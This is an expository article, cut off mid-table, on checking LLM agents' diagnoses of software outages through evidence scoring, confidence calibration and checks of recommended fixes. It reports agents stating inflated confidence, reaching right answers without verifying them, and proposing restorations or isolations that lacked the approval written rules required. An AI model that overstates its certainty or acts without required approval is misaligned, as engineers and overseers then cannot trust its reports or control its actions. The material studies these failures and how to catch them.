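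Other researchers score the evidence directly. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that a label for the final cause can't distinguish reasoning from "keyword luck". In one of its datasets, which has 400 faults, agents also get credit for the key evidence they used from each kind of telemetry. *DataTrace* does something similar for faulty data, using a record of which data came from which source, and uses the score as a reward in training. It also cites AgentLens, a study of programming agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests reached the correct code through chaotic or unverified steps.

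### How Cloud-OpsBench measures evidence

Cloud-OpsBench, by Wang and colleagues, has the most detailed scoring of this kind. It contains 754 faults of 57 types in two test systems. For each fault, it lists the facts an agent has to establish, called milestones, and the tool results that can establish each one.

One of their cases concerns a currency service on Kubernetes. A setting called a selector tells Kubernetes which running programs should receive the service's traffic. The selector required the label "env=production", but the programs didn't have that label, so no traffic reached them. There are four milestones:

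- M1: the service has no programs to send traffic to.
- M2: the selector requires the label.
- M3: the programs lack the label.
- M4: the application's configuration file shows both the selector and the programs' labels.

The evidence is complete if the agent establishes M1 and either M4 or both M2 and M3. Wang and colleagues give partial credit by averaging the scores for facts that are needed together and taking the higher score among alternatives. An agent that established only M1 and M2 would get 1 for the first part and 0.5 for the second, which average to a coverage of 0.75. Its evidence would still be incomplete, because a selector is wrong only if it doesn't match the labels.

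A separate measure counts a fact only if the agent had first established the facts that should lead to it. On the test system Online Boutique, GPT-5 scored 0.70 for coverage and 0.62 when order counted.

The results for three models on that system show that accuracy and complete evidence can diverge in both directions:

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Complete evidence | Correct but incomplete | Complete but wrong |
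|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 9.2% | 21.7% |

Nearly half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses had incomplete evidence. Qwen3-14B more often collected all the evidence it needed and then drew the wrong conclusion. A validator that only counted the items of evidence would pass those incorrect reports.

### Could the scorer have missed valid evidence?

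If an agent found good evidence that the researchers didn't think to list, its diagnosis would score as incomplete despite being well supported. This could easily happen with the currency service, where an agent can read the programs' labels from a list of programs, the description of a single program, or the settings of the deployment that created them. A scorer that accepted only one of these sources would penalize agents for a harmless choice.

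Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by searching every saved tool result for each fact. On average, they accepted about three alternative sets of evidence per milestone. Two experienced reviewers then checked for missing alternatives and other errors, and the team revised 9.4% of the lists.

The researchers also audited 100 runs in which GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.5-27B had given the right answer with incomplete evidence. In 5% of them, the agent had established the cause through valid evidence that wasn't on the list. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between 2% and 11%, so the objection is sound, but unlisted evidence explains only a small part of the gap.

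The audit also suggests that most of these right answers were more than lucky guesses. In 73% of the runs, the agent stopped at an error message that pointed strongly to the right type of fault, without checking the setting or resource behind it. In another 22%, it guessed from evidence that fitted several causes. If GPT-5's runs followed the same pattern, about 7% of all its cases on Online Boutique would be correct guesses, compared with the 33.1% with incomplete evidence.

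Ending the investigation at the message is more dangerous in a real outage than in Cloud-OpsBench. The benchmark gives the agent a list of possible components and fault types, so a strong hint may be enough to pick the right entry, but an engineer has to know which setting to change. The pool messages in payments are such a hint, and the fictional report's conclusion from them was wrong.

### Testing an agent when nothing is wrong

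Every case in these benchmarks contains a real fault. Riddell and colleagues also told their models that a fault had occurred and required them to give three possible causes. An agent that always names a cause can score well on such tests, which don't measure how it behaves after a false alarm.

Large systems always contain minor faults. In a network with thousands of switches, a few cables are producing errors at any moment, and some equipment is being upgraded. An agent biased toward finding a cause can blame an incident on these conditions, citing only genuine log lines, even when they are unrelated to it.

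A team can test whether the agent checks its evidence by asking it to explain a failure during a period when nothing failed. Suppose checkout works normally on a quiet morning, but the payments log still has pool messages from an outage three days earlier. The team asks the agent why checkout is failing. The agent should answer that checkout is working and that the pool messages come from a resolved incident. If it blames the pool, it has ignored both the age of the messages and the absence of a symptom.

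The team should also ask a neutral question, such as "Is anything wrong?", because a question that assumes a failure may push the agent toward finding one. The test set needs real incidents too. Otherwise, an agent that always answered "nothing is wrong" would get a perfect score.

Such a test needs many quiet periods to be informative. If an agent invents no cause in all 40 quiet periods tested, its true rate of false diagnoses could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, a team that gets 100 false alarms a month would receive about seven reports a month about outages that never happened.

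## Measuring whether the stated confidence is justified

Claim 6 in the fictional report gives database overload a 95% chance of being the cause. The validator has rejected that cause, but the 95% figure still needs checking because the same model will write the next report, which may well include the same figure.

### Collecting a record of resolved incidents

One diagnosis can't show whether 95% confidence is too high, because a well-calibrated model is sometimes wrong and an overconfident one is often right. A team therefore has to collect incidents whose cause engineers have since established. For each one, it saves the cause and confidence as the model first wrote them, the model's version, the kind of incident, and whether the cause was correct. The record should cover every report on these incidents, not just those somebody complained about. The team has to leave out incidents whose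 cause nobody could establish, and these are probably harder than average, so the record may make the model look better than it is. Scoring errors can have the same effect, for example when a measure of shared wording gives credit for a wrong cause, as in a case from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026).

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence p, a share p of its claims proves correct:

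P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Suppose the shop has 100 resolved reports from its model:

| Stated confidence | Reports | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| 70% | 40 | 22 | 55% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share correct − average confidence|

The sum runs over groups of reports with similar confidence, n is the number of reports in a group, and N is the total number of reports. For the shop, ECE is 0.60 × |0.65 − 0.95| + 0.40 × |0.55 − 0.70| = 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24. On average, the stated confidence differs from the model's accuracy by 24 percentage points.

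Part of any ECE is due to chance, because the accuracy of a small group of reports rarely matches the stated confidence exactly. A perfectly calibrated model with the same numbers of reports would typically score about 0.04, so chance alone can't explain 0.24. When a model uses many different percentages, the team has to sort them into ranges, and the choice of ranges can change which of two methods looks better, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

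The Brier score avoids grouping by scoring each report separately:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the cause was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. A wrong claim at 95% adds 0.9025 to the sum, while a correct one adds 0.0025. The shop's score is (39 × 0.0025 + 21 × 0.9025 + 22 × 0.09 + 18 × 0.49) / 100, or about 0.30.

The model's causes were correct in 61 of the 100 reports. It would have scored better if it had stated 61% confidence in every report, regardless of the incident. Its Brier score would have been 0.24, and its ECE would have been zero because its stated confidence would have matched its accuracy. But this constant forecast is useless for deciding which reports to trust, because it gives every report the same number.

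AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct reports from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct report has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Forecast for the shop's 100 reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (95% or 70%) | 0.24 | 0.299 | 0.55 |
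| Always 61% | 0 | 0.238 | 0.50 |
| Corrected confidence (65% or 55%) | 0 | 0.236 | 0.55 |

The last row replaces each stated percentage with the share of reports at that confidence level that were correct. This removes the overconfidence, but the Brier score is barely better than the constant forecast's, because the model's two levels of confidence contain very little information about which reports are right.

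A hundred reports are also a small sample. With 39 correct out of 60, the true accuracy of the model's 95% claims could plausibly be from 52% to 76% (a 95% interval). The whole range is far below 95%, so the validator can mark claim 6 as contradicted by the record. The evidence on the 70% claims is weaker, because their interval runs from about 40% to 69% and they may be only slightly overconfident.

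### Confidence in words

Many reports give no percentage. They describe a cause as "likely", say that the evidence "clearly" points to it, or state it as fact. The validator can group reports by the wording they use and count how often the stated cause was correct in each group. For example, if 30 of a model's resolved reports called the cause "likely" and 18 of those causes were correct, that model's "likely" has meant about 60%. Causes stated without qualification need their own group, because readers will probably take them as close to certain.

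A model may use "clearly", "evidently" and "almost certainly" interchangeably, so grouping reports by term leaves too few in each group. The simplest solution is to allow only a short list of terms. The validator also has to check which claim a term applies to. In "the log clearly shows that payments ran out of connections", "clearly" applies to an observation, not to the root cause.

Another option is to have a program choose the words. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, describe an agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to diagnose faults on Kubernetes. A prototype had the model state its own confidence, but the scores were uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario. The researchers replaced them with a label that depends on the share of tool calls that succeeded and on how many of three other kinds of source contributed (runbooks, similar past incidents and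 background files):

| Tool calls that succeeded | No other source | One other source | Two or three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Some, but under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 60% to under 100% | Medium | High | High |
| All | High | High | Very High |

The label is consistent and easy to explain, but it describes how well the search for evidence went, not whether the diagnosis is right. In tests on ten injected faults, reviewers judged that two diagnoses only partly identified the fault, yet both would get "Very High" under these rules. If all the tool calls in the shop's investigation had succeeded, the fictional report would get at least "High" even though it named the wrong cause.

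Six engineers who reviewed the agent's reports disagreed about the confidence label. Two found it useful, while three either ignored it under stress or considered it harmful, partly because a confident label early in an outage can mislead a team. Several suggested that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower the label, but that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports.

### Where a confidence estimate can come from

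The model's own statement is only one possible source:

| Source | How the team obtains it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | Ask for a percentage | Usually too high |
| Token probabilities | Read the probability the model assigned to its answer | Needs access to the model and a fixed list of answers |
| Agreement across runs | Repeat the investigation and count matching causes | Expensive, and runs can share a mistake |
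| A separate assessor | Have another model or a fitted formula rate the diagnosis | Needs resolved incidents |

Several recent studies found that agents' stated confidence was too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted 77%. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents using GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. The shop's invented ECE of 0.24 is at the low end of that range.

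Results on exam-style questions are more mixed. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) found that models' high-confidence answers on Brazilian university entrance exams were correct more than 90% of the time. But *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) found that average confidence consistently exceeded average accuracy on medical questions, and that confidence was often similar for right and wrong answers. High confidence is more likely to be justified on questions that a model usually gets right, so good calibration on school exams is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated when it analyses outages.

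Few calibration results have been published for current models on incident diagnosis, but a model's accuracy limits how confident it can justifiably be on average. Wang and colleagues tested 11 models on Cloud-OpsBench, and the best results were 78% of cases correct on one system and 68% on the other. A model with that accuracy could still be calibrated if it claimed 95% confidence only for the easiest incidents, but not if it did so every time.

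Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) uses these token probabilities to measure confidence in medical diagnoses. The prompt lists numbered diagnoses and allows only a number as the answer, so the probability of that number serves as the confidence. A team could number possible root causes in the same way, such as "1) database overload, 2) connection pool too small, 3) network fault". The method can't account for a cause that isn't on the list, and some providers don't reveal token probabilities. It also works poorly on free text, where the probability of one answer is split between wordings such as "pool exhaustion" and "ran out of connections".

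The medical study also asked the model for its three best guesses with a probability for each, a format that works with any model. This makes the model name alternatives to its preferred cause, which the validator can then test.

To measure agreement, a team runs the same investigation several times. If seven of ten runs blame the database, the agreement is 70%. The set-up that Lu and colleagues studied used about 1.5 million tokens per investigation, so ten runs would take about 15 million. Agreement can also be misleading, because a prominent symptom may lead every run to the same wrong cause. The team therefore needs to check agreement against resolved incidents, as it would any other estimate.

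Asking a model to predict how much its runs would vary takes less compute than repeating the runs, but the predictions are unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how many of 100 repeats of an analysis would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual share when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they didn't.

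A separate assessor is a second model, or a formula fitted to past results, that rates the first model's answer. *Pinocchio* (2026) compared such an assessor with the first model's stated confidence in a production use case. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, the assessor scored 0.867 and stated confidence scored 0.576. The first model gave many answers with 100% confidence that the assessor rated below 1%, and all of those answers were wrong.

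Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration when they told the assessor to look for bugs instead of just judging the result. For a root-cause analysis, that would mean asking the assessor for the most likely mistake in the diagnosis before asking for the percentage chance that it is correct. The assessor should also lower its estimate when the causal reasoning lacks support.

### How confidence changes during a long investigation

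Lin and colleagues asked agents after every step how likely they were to succeed in the end. Two models answered questions that required several look-ups, with at most six steps. Two others carried out tasks in a simulated household, with at most 50. The table shows stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points:

| Model | Task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
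| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Household | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Household | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, although the figure for Gemini is based on only 13 late steps. The overconfidence arose partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going at a late step will fail, and the agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this.

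On the household tasks, the number of steps alone predicted success better than the agents' stated confidence did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the AUROC was 0.755 for step count and 0.533 for stated confidence. For Llama, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293, and the second figure means that Llama tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. On the question task, most runs took about three steps, so step count was little help in predicting success.

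None of these tasks was a diagnosis, and three of the four models were fairly small. But the investigations that Lu and colleagues studied took 31 rounds on average, which is closer to the length of the household tasks. A team can easily check its own records to see whether long investigations reach the wrong cause more often. If they do, the number of rounds may be a better warning sign than the confidence percentage in the report.

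An overall score can hide this drift. For Qwen2.5-32B, underconfidence at early steps partly cancelled overconfidence at late steps, and the calibration error over all steps was 0.125. When Lin and colleagues corrected the forecasts with one formula for all steps, the error fell to 0.028, but the gaps at late steps stayed almost the same.

Calculating confidence in a causal chain from the confidence in each link is also risky, because the answer depends on how the links are related. Suppose a report gives 90% confidence to each of two links. If the links are independent, the chain has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being right. If both links depend on the same log line, so that they are either both right or both wrong, the chance is 90%. If they are never both wrong, the chance is 80%.

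Multiplying the confidence in each link also compounds any overconfidence. When Lin and colleagues multiplied a model's confidence over chains of four questions, calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single questions to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. A report should therefore include a confidence figure for the complete causal claim, and the validator should check that figure against the record.

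### PACE-LM

The first method for estimating confidence in model-written root causes appears to be the one that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *PACE-LM*. It needs only the description of the incident and the proposed cause, so it works with any diagnostic model. GPT-4 acts as the assessor, in four steps:

1. A program searches past incidents for those most similar to the new one and gives GPT-4 about 15 of them, with their known causes.
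2. GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether these incidents contain enough evidence to judge the new one, then answers yes or no several times. The share of yes answers is the first score.
3. GPT-4 compares the proposed cause with the same incidents and rates its truthfulness, support and level of detail. The average rating is the second score.
4. A fitted mapping converts both scores into a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the mapping that gave the lowest ECE on a separate set of incidents.

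The first score matters because GPT-4 judges causes poorly when the past incidents contain little relevant information. In such cases, it tended to rate wrong causes too high and correct ones too low. The fictional shop's ticket system has no record of an earlier database overload. A low first score would indicate that even a high rating for that cause is weak evidence that it is correct.

The data came from 121,308 incidents at an unnamed company. Zhang and colleagues used 98,308 as the searchable history, 2,000 to fit the mapping and 3,000 for testing. They don't account for the other 18,000.

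The researchers tested five diagnostic set-ups, whose causes were correct in 22.3% to 43.4% of cases. ECE with the full method was between 0.053 and 0.084. These are the results for the three set-ups that received the most historical incidents:

| Diagnostic model | Correct causes | ECE, full method | ECE without the first score | ECE without the fitted mapping | ECE without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
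| GPT-4 | 43.4% | 0.082 | 0.157 | 0.118 | 0.261 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3% | 0.053 | 0.156 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Text-DaVinci-003 | 30.5% | 0.072 | 0.189 | 0.176 | 0.395 |

GPT-4's raw ratings were badly calibrated. Most of the improvement in calibration came from asking the model whether it had enough evidence and from fitting the scores to known outcomes.

However, the low ECE doesn't show how well the method separates right causes from wrong ones. The researchers fitted the mapping to minimize ECE, and forecasting 22.3% for every GPT-3.5 Turbo diagnosis would also have given an ECE of about zero. They report neither a Brier score nor an AUROC.

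A check by human reviewers is more informative. Among GPT-4's diagnoses that the method had given 80% to 100% confidence, reviewers judged 86% clearly or very similar to the true cause. So the method could identify diagnoses that were much more reliable than average, though the check doesn't show how many correct diagnoses it gave lower confidence.

Another weakness is that the correctness labels for the test diagnoses came from GPT-4 rather than people. GPT-4 compared each proposed cause with the engineers' own and rated the similarity from 1 to 3. The researchers averaged 512 ratings per diagnosis and counted an average of 2.3 or more as correct, a cut-off they had chosen using human labels. In one set-up, GPT-4 also proposed the causes and assessed them. If it tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, it could do so both when assessing and when labelling, which would make the calibration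 look better than it was.

*ThinkFL* (2025), a later method for locating failures, cites a version of PACE-LM published in 2024 as LM-PACE. More recent work has extended calibration from single answers to whole agent runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a simple model on features of the complete run, and Lin and colleagues report that its tests covered eight benchmarks and several agent designs. The approach suits diagnosis because the record of an investigation contains warning signs, such as repeated queries, that the final report may omit. Senja and colleagues' label is similar to PACE-LM's first score but simpler. It also measures the available evidence, but it has no equivalent of PACE-LM's second score.

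### When to act without checking

A calibrated confidence lets engineers decide whether a diagnosis needs a check before they act on it. Suppose that acting on a wrong cause costs the shop 60 minutes and that a check costs 10. If the cause has a probability p of being right, acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 60 minutes. It is the better choice only if

(1 − p) × 60 < 10, or p > 83%

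In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of acting on a wrong cause. Lin and colleagues trace this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should decline to answer.

The engineers in the fictional report should check the diagnosis before they start doubling the database. The model's 95% claims have been correct only 65% of the time, so the expected loss from acting immediately is 21 minutes. Even at 76%, the top of the plausible range, it would be more than 14 minutes. If the stated 95% were accurate, it would be above the threshold for acting immediately, and the expected loss would be only 3 minutes. Acting on all 60 of the model's 95% claims would have lost the engineers 1,260 minutes, because 21 were wrong. Checking all 60 would have taken 600 minutes.

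A quicker check raises the threshold. Comparing the 97% CPU reading with the saved result might take two minutes, which puts the threshold at 1 − 2/60, or about 97%. That check would be worthwhile even if the model's 95% confidence were accurate.

The calculation assumes that a check always exposes a wrong cause. If checks caught only 80% of wrong causes, the threshold would fall from 83% to 79%. The rule also assumes that the result can change what the engineers do. If they will roll back the release anyway, they can check the diagnosis afterwards.

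Calibration alone doesn't reduce the engineers' work. After correction, the shop's model gives every report either 65% or 55%, so none reaches the 83% threshold and the engineers have to check them all. The confidence estimate saves work only if it can identify a group of reports that are right more often than the threshold requires. In the Pinocchio study, the assessor could select 27% to 35% of answers for automatic action at 90% accuracy, and no other method in the comparison could select a similar share at that accuracy. People would still have to review about two-thirds of the answers, and one in ten of the automatic actions would be based on a wrong answer.

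### Model updates and rare incidents

A record of past reports applies only to the model and set-up that produced them. A new version of the model, a different prompt or an extra tool can change both its accuracy and its stated confidence. An update that makes the model more accurate can still make its confidence less reliable. Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 300 questions as the older Qwen2.5-32B. Gemini answered more of them correctly (71.7% compared with 65.7%), but its calibration error was about twice as high (0.248 compared with 0.125).

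After an update, the team should start a new record. They can fill part of it quickly by running the new version on old incidents whose telemetry they have saved. The agent must not have access to tickets that engineers wrote after those outages, because it could copy the cause from them.

Serious overconfidence may show up after only a few reports. If the new version's 95% claims are correct 95% of the time, there is about a 1% chance that three or more of the first ten are wrong. If their true accuracy is 65%, the chance is 74%. Three errors in ten reports are therefore a good reason to stop relying on the stated confidence.

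Correcting the confidence takes more data. On the question task, Lin and colleagues tested how many completed runs with known outcomes a correction needed. The correction improved calibration in about three-quarters of their trials with 25 runs and in almost all of them with 200. The extra runs didn't make the confidence any better at separating successes from failures.

Accuracy is harder to measure for rare kinds of incident, because even a long record contains few of them. If the shop's 100 reports include five outages caused by expired certificates and the model got four right, its accuracy on such outages could plausibly be anywhere between 38% and 96%. The overall accuracy of 61% doesn't help much, because the model could be much better or worse on certificate outages than on other incidents.

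PACE-LM has the same limitation, because the searchable history contains few informative precedents for a new kind of incident. Its first score should at least be low in such cases, whereas a model may still state 95% confidence as usual. Until the team has resolved enough incidents of that kind, an engineer should check the cause whatever confidence the report states.

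## Checking whether the recommendations follow from the evidence

Claims 7 and 8 in the fictional report are recommendations to double the database's size and restart payments. The validator has to work out what each step would change and whether the record contains a reason to take it.

### Five ways a recommendation can be faulty

| What is wrong | Example from the shop | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has established the cause that the step addresses | Double the database, although it wasn't overloaded | See whether the causal claim passed its own tests |
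| The step would not remove the established cause | Restart payments, which would come back with five connections | Work out what the faulty setting would be afterwards |
| The step does not apply to this system or version | Install a patch for a database driver that the shop doesn't use | Compare the product, version and settings with those in use |
| The step breaks a rule or a required order | Restart payments before anyone has saved its memory for analysis | Compare the plan with the written rules |
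| The risk is greater than the evidence warrants | Move the whole shop to another data centre because of one slow query | Compare the harm from a wrong step with the strength of the evidence |

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) gives two similar examples from security. A model may propose patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist, or shutting down a component unrelated to the incident.

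All five checks need a precise recommendation. "Optimize the database" doesn't specify a setting or a new value, so the validator should send it back before checking anything else. For the last check, the validator also needs to know what the step could break and how quickly someone could undo it. The more harm a wrong step would do, the more certain the engineers need to be of the cause before taking it.

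### Limiting damage and repairing the cause

Engineers often stop an outage before they know what caused it. The shop could hold some customers in a queue so that the payments service receives fewer than 100 requests a second, the most that five connections can serve. Checkout would stop failing. The queue would be a sensible temporary measure but a faulty repair, because the connection pool that caused the outage would still be too small.

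The validator should label each recommended step as limiting damage, repairing the cause or preventing a recurrence. An analysis can recommend a step that limits damage even if the cause isn't established, as long as it gives evidence that the step will relieve the symptom and a plan for removing it later.

Published incident reports often contain more about resolving the incident than about preventing another. *CloudIR-Bench* records the actions that resolved an incident separately from long-term preventive measures. Its counts for five providers total 950 reports, of which 88% include resolution actions and 58% include preventive measures. The share with preventive measures ranges from 41% for Atlassian to 87% for GitHub. A benchmark built from such reports can't grade a model's advice on prevention when the provider published no preventive measures.

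*SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for agents that respond to break-ins, grades the diagnosis out of three points and the repair plan out of two. A plan with dangerous steps, such as ones that could destroy data, gets zero however good the rest is. This is a sensible rule for any validator, because if scores were averaged across steps, a plan with a dangerous step could still score well.

### Checking a plan against written rules

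Many organizations have rules about who may take which step during an incident, and in what order. A program can check a plan against these rules if someone first puts both into a fixed format. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, May 2026) applied this kind of check to plans that models wrote for security analysts, using 200 real incidents from an organization in the financial sector.

For each incident, the model had to choose from five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator passwords, block an outside address, or restore a machine. There were four rules of three types:

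| Type of rule | Rule in the study | What the program does with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Isolate the machine if the logs show a particular sign that an attacker is running commands on it | Adds the missing step |
| Prohibited before | Do not restore a machine before collecting evidence from it | Adds the missing step in front |
| Requires approval | Do not restore a machine without approval, and do not isolate one without approval (two rules) | Removes the step, or holds it for a person to approve |

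Suppose a plan's only step is to restore a machine. The program first adds a step before it to collect evidence. It then finds no approval for the restoration and removes that step, leaving only the evidence collection and a record of both violations. The repaired plan follows the rules but no longer restores the machine.

Each model planned a response to every incident twice, once with the rules written into its instructions and once without. The table shows the share of plans that broke at least one rule before the program repaired them:

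| Source of the plan | Rules not in the instructions | Rules in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text more than doubled Claude's violation rate and slightly reduced GPT-5.2's. Barbieri and colleagues suggest several reasons, including differences in how the models rank instructions, but they didn't test them. The study used only one wording of the rules, and another might have worked better. Still, the result is a good reason to check the finished plan with a program rather than rely on the instructions.

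The high rates make the plans look more dangerous than they were. All 466 violations were steps that lacked approval (431 restorations and 35 isolations). The models only proposed steps for an analyst to review and had no way to obtain approval, so a violation could be a good step that still needed permission. In the main experiment, the program removed these steps. For a root-cause analysis, it is usually better to hold them for approval, because removing them could hide the right fix from the engineers.

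The analysts' plans had no violations in any of the 200 incidents, but the comparison with the models is uneven. The data contain no restorations by analysts, and the researchers inferred approval for the analysts' isolations from the type of task rather than from approval logs. The analysts could therefore hardly have broken the rules that the models broke.

No incident or plan in the main experiment met the conditions for the mandatory and ordering rules, so the program never applied them. The researchers tested those repairs separately with a larger set of 18 candidate rules, 17 of which took effect. This test shows that the program can apply such rules, but it doesn't measure how often models break them.

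A plan can also comply with every rule and have no support in the evidence. The models proposed blocking an outside address 90 times, and all 90 proposals passed regardless of what the logs showed, because no rule covered that step. Similarly, if the shop's only rule about databases is that the database team must approve a larger one, claim 7 would comply once the team approved it, even though database CPU was only at 35%.

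### Checking whether a fix applies to this system

Software advice usually holds only for certain versions and settings. A validator can check the advice against a description of the system, provided the description is accurate.

*RAVEN* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes this comparison when it handles alerts about attacks on websites. A model first classifies the attack. Once an analyst approves the classification, the model looks up the version and configuration of the targeted service and decides whether the attack could affect it. In a template injection, for example, an attacker slips code into the template a server uses to build its pages, which works only if the server's template software processes text from users. If the service isn't vulnerable, the agent explains why and stops. Otherwise it proposes a firewall rule and configuration changes, using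 a short file that lists the machines, their roles, their services and the connections between them.

The idea is useful, but there is little evidence yet on how well it works. RAVEN's published scores measure whether it recognizes attacks, not whether its fixes are right. Pironti and colleagues judged the fixes by inspection, on a test system with one router, one firewall and one web server, and gave no scores. They had also made the web application vulnerable on purpose, so the test can't show how reliably the agent would reject an unnecessary fix. RAVEN is based on a method that checks whether retrieved documents support the model's output, but the prototype leaves out this check.

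Pironti and colleagues warn that an outdated description leads directly to wrong advice. If the shop's file still listed 50 connections for payments, a validator relying on it would conclude that the pool needed no repair. The validator should read the setting from the running service instead.

### Retrieving remedies from authoritative sources

Another way to avoid inventing fixes is to take them from a trusted source. *POLAR* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) does this for known software vulnerabilities. It first splits reports that cover several vulnerabilities into one profile per vulnerability, listing the affected product and versions. It then searches for remedies in vendors' security bulletins, two public vulnerability catalogues and ATT&CK, a public collection of attack techniques and countermeasures. Finally, it filters out remedies for other products or versions and advice that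 newer guidance has replaced.

Tang and colleagues compared the retrieved remedies with lists from official sources. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the system finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows F1 scores out of 100. The last column gives the best result from the earlier systems in the comparison:

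| Kind of remedy | POLAR with GPT-5 | Without the first stage | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 94.3 | 86.2 | 33.6 |
| ATT&CK countermeasures | 81.5 | 74.2 | 54.2 |
| Notes and workarounds | 90.3 | 82.1 | 28.7 |
| Vendor advisories | 82.3 | 75.1 | 30.9 |

The scores are high, and separating the vulnerabilities first clearly helps. But the correct answers came largely from the same sources that POLAR searches, so the scores mostly show that it can find the listed remedy. Nobody installed a patch to see whether it worked or broke something else. The tests that removed one part of the system at a time never removed the filter for products and versions, which matters most to whether a remedy applies.

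Retrieval also works only for problems that somebody has documented. No public catalogue contains a remedy for the shop's pool, because the shop's own release changed the setting. The authoritative source here is the shop's release history, which shows that the previous value was 50.

### Generating several actions and choosing one

A system can also have a model propose several actions and choose the most promising. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) developed such a method for responding to cyberattacks in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*. They trained a fairly small model, the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 68,000 incidents paired with responses. Their system also looks up current information about any vulnerability or address in the logs.

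The method treats recovery as six goals: contain the attack, determine its extent, preserve evidence, remove the attacker, harden the system and restore service. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The model writes three candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, the model predicts which goals the action would achieve. It then keeps choosing actions and predicting their results until it has reached all six goals.
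3. The system runs this simulation three times per candidate and averages the number of steps.
4. It selects the candidate with the lowest average.

Hammar and colleagues call an action "hallucinated" if it leaves the expected number of remaining steps unchanged. Restarting payments would fit this definition because it gets the shop no closer to recovery. An action that makes things worse doesn't fit the definition, although a good simulation should rule it out too.

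The researchers prove that the system will not select a hallucinated action if the following condition holds:

δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest number of steps that any useful action saves on average. J is the longest expected recovery from any starting point, and J′ is the model's estimate of it. η is an upper bound on the error in the model's predictions and lies between 0 and 2, with 0 for perfect predictions. The proof also assumes that the system runs enough simulations, that both recovery times are finite, and that at least one candidate is useful.

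Under this condition, if a useful action saves at least one step and both recovery times are 10 steps, η has to be below 1 / (2 × 10 × 11), or about 0.0045, so the model's predictions would have to be almost perfect.

A second result concerns the case in which every candidate is hallucinated. If each has a probability h of being hallucinated, all N are hallucinated with probability h^N, so more candidates should help. The team has to estimate h by checking a sample of L actions, and the risk of underestimating it by at least ε is limited:

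P(true rate ≥ measured rate + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L)

Hammar and colleagues used 30 sampled actions, so at 99% confidence the true hallucination rate could be up to 28 percentage points above the measured one. If they had measured 20%, for example, the true rate could be 48%, and the chance that all three candidates were hallucinated could be 11%.

An average rate can also make extra candidates look more useful than they are. Suppose a model always proposes useless actions for half of all incidents and never does so for the other half. Its average failure rate is 50%, so if failures were independent, three candidates would all fail in 12.5% of incidents. But here all three fail in 50% of incidents, and generating more candidates wouldn't lower that rate.

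In the experiments, the rate of hallucinated actions fell more slowly with extra candidates than the theory predicts. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the conditions of their first result weren't fully met, which they attribute to running only three simulations per candidate.

They tested the method on logs from 25 attacks and five false alarms. The table shows averages, with recovery measured in steps rather than minutes and an action with unnecessary parts counting as two steps:

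| Set-up | Steps to recovery | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
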